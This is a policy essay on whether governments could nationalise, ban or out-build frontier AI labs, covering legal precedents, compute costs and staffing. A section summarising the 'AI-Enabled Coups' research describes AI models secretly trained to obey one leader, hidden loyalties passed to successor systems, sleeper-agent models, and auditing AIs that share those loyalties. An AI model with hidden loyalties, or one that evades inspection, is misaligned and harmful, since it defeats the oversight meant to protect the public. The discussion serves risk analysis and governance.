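A president who wanted to seize a lab would need a statute authorizing it. In April 1952, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike that Truman feared would interrupt weapons production for the Korean War. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman this power. Congress had considered granting a similar power five years earlier and rejected it.

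Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the most influential part of the case. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. In 1952 the Defense Production Act included the requisition power, but Truman had not followed its procedures. The Act no longer includes that power, so a president who seized an AI lab today would have even less legal authority than Truman had.

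Congress could nationalise a lab by law, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation", which courts usually take to mean the market price. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported. By 4 December its shares were about 45 per cent above their offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. Sanders's office values a half stake in the largest AI companies at $7 trillion, so buying them outright would cost about $14 trillion, or roughly two years of federal spending.

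The government could pay with bonds, but at an assumed interest rate of 4 per cent, borrowing $2.2 trillion to buy Anthropic would cost $88 billion a year. The company made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so its profits would not cover the interest. The government would also inherit about $895 billion of spending commitments. The price would depend heavily on the date. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of listing, and buying the whole company then would have cost over $600 billion less than on 4 December.

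Congress might look for a cheaper formula. When the government ran the railways during and after the First World War, it paid their owners based on the railways' average income over three earlier years. An AI company with little or no past profit would receive almost nothing under that formula. Its owners would challenge the formula, and since 1893 the Supreme Court has held that judges, not Congress, decide what compensation is just.

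Sanders would avoid paying for the shares by making the transfer a tax. Courts give Congress wide freedom over taxes, but opponents could argue that a levy on a few companies, payable only in shares, is in effect a taking. They could also argue that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The result is uncertain because Congress has never tried anything like it on this scale.

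Banning frontier work outside the public project might cost much less than buying the labs. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close to free their workers and equipment for more urgent work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation, because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them. A permanent ban in peacetime would be harder to defend than a temporary wartime order. But a lab under such a ban could still sell its existing models, which would help the government argue that it had regulated the business rather than taken it. Forcing the lab to hand over its training methods would be legally riskier, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property.

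The journalist Spencer Ackerman thinks the government should take over the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few "oligarchs" should not control it. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted the state to confiscate the companies under the Defense Production Act. He points out that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, while the public cannot see inside the labs to check. If that estimate is even roughly right, it is hard to justify letting shareholders decide whether to take the risk. But Ackerman's legal route doesn't work, because the Act no longer contains a power to requisition property and the Fifth Amendment would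 require payment under any statute.

In the R Street Institute commentary, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation, which includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that companies in a market discover what works by trying many different things, whereas officials who co-owned AI would have to choose which companies and technical solutions to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His argument is strongest against an exclusive project, in which one bad technical decision could hold back the whole field. It is much weaker against a passive 5 per cent stake, which would not require officials to choose anything. Competition alone also gives a lab little reason to stop dangerous research if its rivals will carry on.

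### The atomic precedent

The United States has made a new technology a state monopoly before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act made the government the only legal owner of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb or reactor) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Companies could work for the commission under contract but could not run atomic energy businesses of their own. The Act also banned patents on atomic weapons, made information about them secret unless the commission released it, and promised compensation to anyone who lost material or patents.

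Congress could do this fairly easily because the government already owned the plants and there was no private atomic industry to buy out. The government could also track fissionable material, which is scarce and very hard to make. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, so an AI monopoly would probably have to track chips instead. Even the atomic monopoly bound only people under American jurisdiction, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

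The full monopoly lasted eight years. By 1954 President Eisenhower wanted a civilian nuclear industry, and Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let companies patent civilian inventions and own and operate reactors under licence. The Act also made it easier to share information with allies. The government kept control of weapons. It also continued to own the reactor fuel and lease it to operators until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

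A public AI project could begin with a similar division, keeping the largest training runs for itself and licensing companies to adapt and sell the resulting models. The boundary would be harder to draw than it was in 1954, because a power reactor and a bomb are different machines, while the same AI model can write office software and search for weaknesses in cryptography.

### The danger of a single project

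A government that overcame all these obstacles and put frontier AI into one project could set safety conditions for the whole domestic field, but whoever controlled the project might have more power than anyone should. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed version of this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

They start from the fact that even dictators need other people. A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers who will follow him, and a president who wants to rule illegally needs officials who will carry out the orders. If enough people refuse, they can stop either of them. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check if it obeyed one person. For example, a military might rush to deploy such systems during a crisis without settling whether they should follow the law or the head of state when the two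 conflict.

The loyalty could also be secret. The leader of an AI project could have a model trained to serve him while it appeared to serve everyone, then use it to build the same loyalty into its successors, including systems the military later bought. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI far better than any human at hacking, weapons design or political strategy, and could use it to plan the coup.

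A single project would make all this easier. When several labs have similar abilities, their experts can look for secret loyalties in one another's models, and a government can use one lab's AI to monitor another's. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside may know enough to inspect it, and the AI systems it uses for audits may share the secret loyalties of the models they check. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so fewer people would be able to use them. The armed forces would depend on one supplier, so a hidden flaw in its models could affect every system they used.

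The argument concerns AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and no coup has yet happened this way. But the first steps require only that leaders want obedient systems and that people fail to inspect those systems properly, and both are plausible. The three researchers accept that a single project might reduce other dangers, such as racing and theft, but they recommend avoiding one unless it is necessary for that purpose. They also prefer partnerships with private companies to nationalisation. The routes that leave companies most independent are therefore the safest against a coup, although they give the government the least power to impose safety rules.

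Hadshar and Davidson had already weighed one project against several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expected a single project to reduce racing between Western labs but found its effects on security and on competition with China unclear. Their best guess was that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stressed their uncertainty. They thought how well projects were designed mattered more than how many there were.

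They also rejected the claim that frontier AI will end up in one project anyway because of its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that building AGI costs $100 billion and earns $250 billion. Two projects that split the market equally would each make a $25 billion profit, so a second company would have a reason to enter. High costs may therefore reduce the number of labs but still leave more than one.

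### Ways to share the power

Supporters of a single project can reply that several countries could control it together. Under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" proposal, the United States would need most of the other founders to agree to the biggest decisions. A president planning to misuse the project would have to deceive or defy allied governments as well as Congress. That is a real obstacle, but most of the world would still have no vote. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI progress accelerated enough.

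Allied control can also disappear once a project succeeds. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States each promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without the other's consent. Three years later the Atomic Energy Act cut Britain off from most American atomic information, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto. The United States held the material and the plants, so Britain could do little to prevent this. Allies of an American AI project would be in a stronger position if they kept control of something the project needed, such as data centres on their own territory or the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips.

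Another option is to divide authority within one country. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the public project to the initial training and safety testing of models, while competing companies adapt them and sell access. The project would then have no customers of its own, and many people outside it would be using models nearly as good as its best. But Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan they thought robust enough, and asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. President Trump's dismissals at the TVA showed that a board can be disabled, which would be harder to do to a competitor.

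Advocates of public control can also reply that a few companies already hold much of this power. *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led one difficult science benchmark, and it counts company executives among the people most likely to attempt a coup. A chief executive who can replace staff with obedient AI may face fewer checks than an official who answers to courts and a legislature. The status quo is therefore dangerous too, and a government might reasonably want the power to inspect or stop any of these companies. It could have that power without merging them, and a merger would remove the protection they provide against one another.

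Private labs also provide some protection against the government. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons because it was a separate company with other customers. This protection was incomplete because other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. But the public learned of the disagreement, and Congress had a chance to settle it. If Anthropic had been a division of a public project, Hegseth's demand might have been an internal instruction, and its managers could have resigned but could not have refused on the company's behalf.

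Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with today's light regulation of private labs. They judge that a national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people could obtain dangerous models, but would raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. They also judge that the risk of losing control of AI would remain high. They favour building the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. To get the safety benefits of exclusivity without a single dominant lab, a government could start by restricting a narrow activity, such as training above a set amount of compute, and license several companies to do it.

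## What a frontier project costs

A government that wanted to build frontier AI itself, rather than buy the labs or close them down, would have to match much of the labs' spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.6 billion, or $190 million a day. At that rate, EFAI's starting fund of a little over €1 billion would have lasted about six days. A public lab could avoid some of Anthropic's costs, such as marketing, but it would still have to pay for compute.

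### The parts of the bill

Researchers usually compare collections of AI chips by measuring them in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, so a newer chip may count as several.

Builders measure data centres by their electrical power. A centre with one gigawatt (GW) for its servers costs about $44 billion to build, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by the research organisation Epoch AI. About $30 billion of this goes on servers and other computing hardware, and the other $14 billion on buildings, cooling and power equipment. Nvidia's next generation of hardware, Vera Rubin, could raise the total to $47 billion, according to an estimate by the manufacturer Foxconn reported in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn puts the electricity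 at only about $1.3 billion a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use from cloud companies. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 it used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to run its models for around a billion users. If it split the 2026 budget the same way, it would spend about $25 billion on each.

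The final training run, which produces the model that a lab releases, is only part of the research half. Epoch AI found that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments, and that other labs show the same pattern. Researchers try many designs on a small scale and discard most of them. A government that budgeted only for the final run would leave out most of the research compute.

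Labs rarely publish the cost of a final training run, but it can be roughly estimated. Running a million H100-equivalents for 100 days takes 2.4 billion GPU-hours, which would cost €4.8 billion at the €2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for EFAI. That price is realistic, since OpenAI's budget and average fleet size in 2025 imply a little under $2 per GPU-hour.

| Part of the bill | Rough figure |
|---|---|
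| Servers and other computing hardware | $30 billion per GW |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | $14 billion per GW |
| Electricity | $1.3 billion a year per GW |
| One final training run (a million H100-equivalents for 100 days) | €4.8 billion |
| All research and training compute (OpenAI, 2026) | $25 billion |
| Running models for users (OpenAI, 2026) | $25 billion |
| Staff (3,000 people at an average of €500,000) | €1.5 billion a year |

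The first three rows cover the costs of owning a data centre and the next three cover ways of using one, so adding up the column would count the compute twice. The staffing figure comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). Even at that generous average, staff would cost much less than compute.

A public lab that served few users could save up to half the compute bill. But it would give up the revenue that pays for much of a private lab's research.

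### How far EFAI's computing time would go

EFAI's planned 100 million GPU-hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running nonstop. EFAI could also use more chips for less time, such as the whole of the German supercomputer JUPITER for just under six months of each year.

This is plenty for research on new methods but very little for training a frontier model. An experiment on 1,000 chips for a week would take 168,000 GPU-hours, and EFAI could run almost 600 of these a year. Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the training of Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a large training run gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. Grok 3 would therefore have needed about 280 million GPU-hours, nearly three years of EFAI's allocation. EFAI could train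 a model the size of GPT-4, from 2023, in under two months.

The largest private sites are about a hundred times bigger than EFAI's allocation. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three at the top in November:

| Site | Main users | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 megawatts |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and others | 946 megawatts |
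| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 megawatts |

These are estimates from satellite images, permits and other records, and about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI separately projected that Colossus 2 would pass about a million H100-equivalents in July and that Abilene would reach that level in November. According to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026), SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was on course to have about 1.44 million chips across all its sites.

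### The European gigafactories

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are closer to this scale. The Commission is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (Associated Press, 2026). McNeil writes that each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, nearly nine times EFAI's allocation. The Dutch industry body Holland High Tech gives more precise figures: three sites with at least 100,000 chips and four with at least 75,000, or at least 600,000 in total.

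The sites will start much smaller. The four medium-sized ones need only match Europe's most powerful AI computing centre at first, and each can receive up to €100 million from the EU in the first phase and up to €400 million in the second, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The three larger ones can each receive up to €200 million and then up to €800 million, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The EU would therefore contribute at most €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and member countries would add to that. When the contest opened in July 2026, only about €1 billion of the €30 billion total was committed, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026).

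The gigafactories will face much larger competitors by the time they open. EuroHPC, which runs the contest, expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and to have the sites working within 18 months, which means the second half of 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). In the last quarter of that year, one private American site, Stargate New Mexico, should have about 5.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Even if each European chip did the work of ten H100s, a full-sized gigafactory with 100,000 chips would have only a fifth as much compute as Stargate New Mexico, and all seven gigafactories together would have slightly more.

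Consortia led by companies will build and run the gigafactories, which governments will not own either. The EU and its member countries will buy computing time as "anchor" customers, which gives them a large customer's leverage over the operators. Governments could, for example, buy time only from sites that report very large training runs. But a frontier lab with its own computing power in Texas or New Mexico could ignore such a rule.

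### What a European institute would have cost in 2024

In their 2024 report for CFG, Juijn and colleagues itemised the cost of an institute able to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The total was €31.5 billion over three years.

| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each |
| Networking | €5 billion | A mark-up of 28% within racks and 15% between them |
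| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |

The stated assumptions actually give somewhat more for networking and less for electricity, but these differences cancel out and the total is about right.

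Each GB200 superchip contains two AI chips and is worth about five H100s, so the institute would have had about a million H100-equivalents. That is about two and a half times OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI estimates at about 386,000. A year later, before the institute could have finished building, OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The institute's planned compute was by then a little over half of OpenAI's.

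CFG's target still looks reasonable for a lab with few users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about half of its computing capacity to serve customers, which left perhaps 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. An institute that met CFG's target and used all its chips for research would have had slightly more. But OpenAI then tripled its compute budget for 2026, so that lead would probably have lasted only a few months.

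Construction would also have cost more than CFG expected. Stargate Abilene has about as much compute as the proposed institute, but its servers need 824 megawatts, while CFG planned for 470. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, a site like that costs about $36 billion (€32 billion) to build and equip, compared with the €24.5 billion CFG allowed.

The cost of compute is falling, however. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin hardware costs only slightly more than a gigawatt of the current generation and provides much more compute. Abilene has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per GW, while Stargate New Mexico should have 2.9 million. A government that waited until 2028 would get more than twice as much compute for a similar price, although by then it would need far more to compete.

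### How big an American project could be

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if the government started a national AI project, pooled the private sector's compute in it, and spent about as large a share of national income on it as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. They concluded that the run could reach about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

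They reached this figure in two ways. First, they took Apollo's peak share of the economy, which would be about $244 billion a year today, and assumed the project would spend that much for three years. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware and assumed each dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing speed every year. A 100-day run on the resulting chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Second, they projected Nvidia's sales in the United States and assumed the project could use nearly all the chips. That gave about 27 million H100-equivalents and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

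Berg and Ho found that power was a smaller obstacle than they had expected. The chips would need about 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average, but American companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho also suggested requisitioning power from nearby plants, though that would require new legislation.

The time needed for experiments may be a more serious problem. Labs usually increase the size of their training runs in steps and fix what goes wrong at each one. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a project trying to grow a thousandfold in two or three years might not have time for this. A war over Taiwan could persuade Washington to start the project, but it would also interrupt the supply of chips.

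Much of the gain would come from combining existing compute. Berg and Ho thought that this alone could give the project four or five times as much compute as the largest lab. Epoch AI's later figures suggest a slightly smaller multiple. The five leading American labs together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times OpenAI's total. A government that absorbed the labs could therefore have far more compute than any one of them had, without buying more chips, though it would have to deal with the legal obstacles and pay the owners.

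The estimate dates from July 2025 and looks less extravagant compared with private spending since then. Three years at Apollo's peak share would cost about $730 billion. Anthropic alone has committed to spend $895 billion, though over an unstated number of years.

### Manhattan, Apollo and CERN

Advocates often name these three projects together, but they differed greatly in size. The simplest fair way to compare them is by one year of spending, using the peak year if there was one, both in today's prices and as a share of the sponsors' national income.

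| Project | One year's spending in today's prices | Share of sponsors' national income | Same share of the US economy today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | About $17 billion | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| NASA, at the peak of Apollo | About $60 billion | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| CERN, a recent year | About $1.5 billion | About 0.006% | About $2 billion |
| CFG's proposed institute, yearly average | About $12 billion | About 0.06% | About $17 billion |

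The American shares come from Berg and Ho. The figures for CERN and CFG's institute are rough. They use the combined income of CERN's member countries and of the EU, respectively.

The column of today's prices shows what each budget would buy in ordinary goods. The share of income is a better guide to the sacrifice, because the American economy is many times larger than in 1944. By either measure, an institute funded at CERN's level could not build frontier models. CFG's version, though named after CERN, would take about ten times CERN's share of income and so need a much larger political commitment.

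OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is almost three times what the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year, in today's prices, but less than half as large as a share of the American economy. A rich country could afford a frontier project, but would have to fund it on the scale of a wartime weapons programme or a moon landing.

### Why the bill comes back every year

CERN still does leading research with its largest accelerator, which opened in 2008. A frontier AI lab's equipment falls behind much faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year.

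Chips also get better, but not quickly enough to make up for this. A public lab with a fixed annual budget might be able to pay for one frontier training run in its first year. If each euro bought 30 per cent more compute every year, as in Berg and Ho's calculation, the lab could afford a run 1.3 times as large in its second year. The frontier run would by then be five times as large, so the lab could pay for 26 per cent of it. That share would fall to about 7 per cent in the third year and about 2 per cent in the fourth.

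The lab's models would still improve every year. Its researchers would find ways to do more with the same compute, as would their competitors. But the lab's share of frontier spending would soon be very small, and so would any leverage that depended on matching the private models.

Growth this fast cannot last forever. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they have to borrow, use up savings or slow down. If the compute in a frontier run only doubled each year, a fixed budget would be much less of a handicap, because the public lab could still pay for 65 per cent of a run in its second year and 27 per cent in its fourth.

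For now, private labs can raise their spending quickly because they have customers. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, and investors and lenders provide additional money in the hope of future profits. OpenAI could triple its compute budget in one year, while a public lab usually has to ask a legislature for more funding.

The EU's AI gigafactories show how slow public funding can be. In November 2026 the organisers moved the deadline for the four medium-sized sites from 3 December to 4 February so that member countries could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Most of the public money also depends on the EU's budget from 2028 onwards, which is unfinished.

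A government has some financial advantages over a company. It can usually borrow more cheaply, and it can keep paying for research that will never make a profit. It could also commit money for several years, with automatic increases tied to the cost of a frontier training run. But finance ministers would resist a budget that might triple every year, and legislators would lose some of the control that regular funding votes give them over the lab.

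Income from licences and renting out chips would help cover the cost. Juijn and colleagues point out that renting out the chips would also recover much of the investment if the research failed. But chips lose value quickly, so a government would recover much more by renting them out in the first year than in the fourth.

### Following a few months behind

A public lab might save money by aiming to stay a few months behind the frontier. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* compared models on benchmark scores compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

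A longer delay saves more on the final run. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a run that matches the frontier of three months ago costs about two-thirds as much as a current one. The figure falls to about 45 per cent with a six-month delay, 20 per cent with one year and 4 per cent with two. A lab only three months behind would therefore still need an enormous budget, which would have to grow as fast as the leaders'.

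Followers probably save more than this, because they can avoid many of the experiments that use most of a leading lab's research compute. Once a company has shown that a method works, others don't have to test all the alternatives, and they can also use improvements that make training cheaper. Some also train their models on a leading model's answers. The big American labs forbid competitors from doing this, and a public institution could hardly ignore their terms.

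No public project has yet come as close to the frontier as the best open-weight companies have, so staying three months behind it would be a considerable achievement for a public lab and would not be cheap.

Juijn and colleagues argue against a modest effort because it could waste all the money spent on it. They expect a slightly inferior model to attract almost no users in a market where most customers choose the best product. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, add that catching up will cost more the longer Europe waits. These are good reasons not to compete for customers with an inferior model, but they matter less if the government wants the model for its own use or to train its own experts.

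A government that only wants a model three months behind the frontier can download Kimi and pay just for the chips to run it. To justify the expense of training its own model, a public lab has to provide something a download does not, such as staff who have managed a large training run or knowledge of exactly what went into the model.

A follower with those advantages would keep some leverage. Its model could replace a private supplier's for routine work, and would be close enough to the newest models to serve as a comparison in safety tests.

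With a public lab six months behind the frontier, the government would lose most of its influence over new dangers. The lab would probably not have found the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 before Anthropic and OpenAI did, so officials would still have depended on the companies to report them. The delay may also be longer for the abilities that worry governments most. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. All these comparisons use released models, so a follower is further behind the models that companies are still testing internally.

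Following also depends on other labs doing frontier work first. If a government barred private companies from that work, its own project would have to pay for the failed experiments and the first attempt at every new method, unless it could copy a foreign lab. This cheaper strategy therefore suits a public lab that operates alongside private ones, but that arrangement gives the government the least power over what those companies do.

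## Recruiting researchers and engineers

Staff would cost a public lab much less than chips, but they may be harder to get. Chip makers will sell to most friendly governments, whereas a leading researcher can refuse to work for one. Petropoulos and colleagues write that European AI projects have always been short of concentrated talent, computing power and funding. EFAI aims to keep researchers in Europe. A project that wanted to reach the frontier quickly would also have to hire people away from private labs.

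### The people a frontier lab needs

A lab needs a few research leaders who can tell which ideas are worth an expensive experiment, because poor judgement wastes a lot of compute. Well-known leaders also attract other researchers. Reddel and Pataki advise Europe to copy the British and American AI safety institutes, which hired the respected scientists Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano.

A public frontier AI project needs many more engineers who have kept very large training runs going. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, it used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on a million chips would stop about every three minutes. Engineers have to find the faulty part and restart from a saved copy, losing as little work as possible. They learn this mainly by doing it, and few organisations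 outside the big labs run jobs of that size. Reddel and Pataki therefore expect Europe to need people from industry to build its computing clusters.

Security staff protect the model weights and the lab's methods. Governments have an advantage in filling these roles because their intelligence agencies already employ such people and can lend them to a public project.

### Pay

In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. EFAI's private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year, which would pay for about three people on those terms. Such offers are rare, but ordinary pay at the frontier labs is also far above public-sector salaries.

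| Employer | Date | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, highest reported offer | 2025 | About $62 million |
| OpenAI, average share award on top of salary | 2025 | About $1.5 million |
| Leading US labs, advertised base salary for research engineers | 2025 | Often above $300,000 |
| CFG's proposed European institute, assumed average | 2024 | €500,000 |
| US civil service, ceiling of the main pay scale | 2026 | $197,200 |
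| UK AI Security Institute, below senior leaders | 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute, lead scientist for a national language model | 2026 | £96,000–£115,000 |
| CERN, mid-career engineer | Mid-2020s | Very roughly 100,000–130,000 Swiss francs, free of national income tax |

OpenAI's average is more than seven times the most that the UK institute pays its ordinary staff. That average is probably well above what a typical OpenAI employee receives, because a few enormous awards pull it up, and the shares could lose value. The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* is the closest of the public jobs to leading a frontier project, but its top salary is lower than the UK institute's.

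A rich government could afford to pay researchers and engineers more. Giving 3,000 people an extra $1.5 million each would cost $4.5 billion a year, less than a fifth of what OpenAI probably spends on research compute. The obstacle is mostly political, since voters and other public employees would object.

The United States already has ways around its ceiling on federal pay. Contractors run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, so the scientists there are not civil servants. Congress also lets the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) match the pay at private utilities, and its chief executive received about $10 million in 2024. Such pay can draw political attacks. In 2020 President Trump called the chief executive's pay ridiculous when he fired two TVA board members in a dispute over outsourcing.

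A public lab would find it harder to match the shares. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped to found the UK institute, had put money into Anthropic early on. He gave up his shares once he had joined the institute, so that his investments would not conflict with his new job. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and about $2.2 trillion by 4 December 2026. Even if new share issues had diluted a holding by two-thirds, $10,000 of shares would have grown to more than $1.8 million. But Anthropic's stock market listing could eventually help public recruiters, because employees who have sold their shares can afford to accept a lower salary.

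The founders SPRIND backs keep their shares, and Next Frontier AI also offers them legal and strategic support. This makes the job much more attractive, but the founders work for themselves, not the government.

### Hiring at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best test so far of whether a government can hire from the AI labs. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 to study the most serious risks from advanced AI, mainly by testing companies' models. The Star put its staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, but AISI has reported more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams.

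Many recruits to the UK's AI Security Institute gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) judges that the institute has been effective at bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay.

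The institute had to bend the civil service's pay rules to do this. The AI Security Institute's job advert *Misuse Red Team* lists five salary levels, each made up of a base salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so an expert earns almost twice the base salary. The employer also contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary to a pension, which is about £21,600 a year at that level.

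Hiring was also too slow. AI specialists are used to starting a job about a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*. British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service posts, but the commission can make exceptions. In 2024 it began giving AISI "class approvals", which let the institute fill a small number of specialist posts of an agreed type without that competition. The commission monitored how the institute used them and later raised the limit. Candidates still face several interviews and technical tests, so hiring someone within a week is probably unusual.

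Other civil service practices hinder recruitment. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions rigid promotion rules and recruitment that hides applicants' names, which can make it harder to spot someone with a rare skill.

AISI offers its researchers early access to several frontier models, plenty of compute for testing, opportunities to publish, and no pressure to ship a product. A public frontier project would struggle to offer all of these. It would probably have to keep its most important results secret, and even AISI keeps much of its research private.

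Compute would be the bigger difficulty. CERN can recruit physicists on modest salaries partly because nobody else has a comparable accelerator, but in AI, private companies own the best equipment. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training and roughly 4,000 employees. That is more than 200 H100-equivalents per employee, including those who did no research. EFAI's planned allocation would give only about fifty people that much. A small public lab could therefore match OpenAI's compute per employee, but it could not offer researchers the chance to work on a frontier training run.

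Purpose attracts people but may not keep them. Some staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) describe their time there as a "tour of duty". By late 2026 its *Careers* page listed Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute also had an interim director in May and, by the end of November, two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). A testing body can benefit from this turnover because new recruits know the labs' latest methods, but it would do more damage to a lab in the middle of a two-year programme.

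AISI's success in recruiting is encouraging, but a frontier lab would be much harder to staff. CFG's institute would need 3,000 people, about thirty times as many, and those willing to take a large pay cut for a cause are likely to join first. AISI also tests other people's models, and companies don't tell it how they trained them. Its record is therefore weak evidence that a government could recruit the engineers needed to keep a million chips running.

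### The American counterpart

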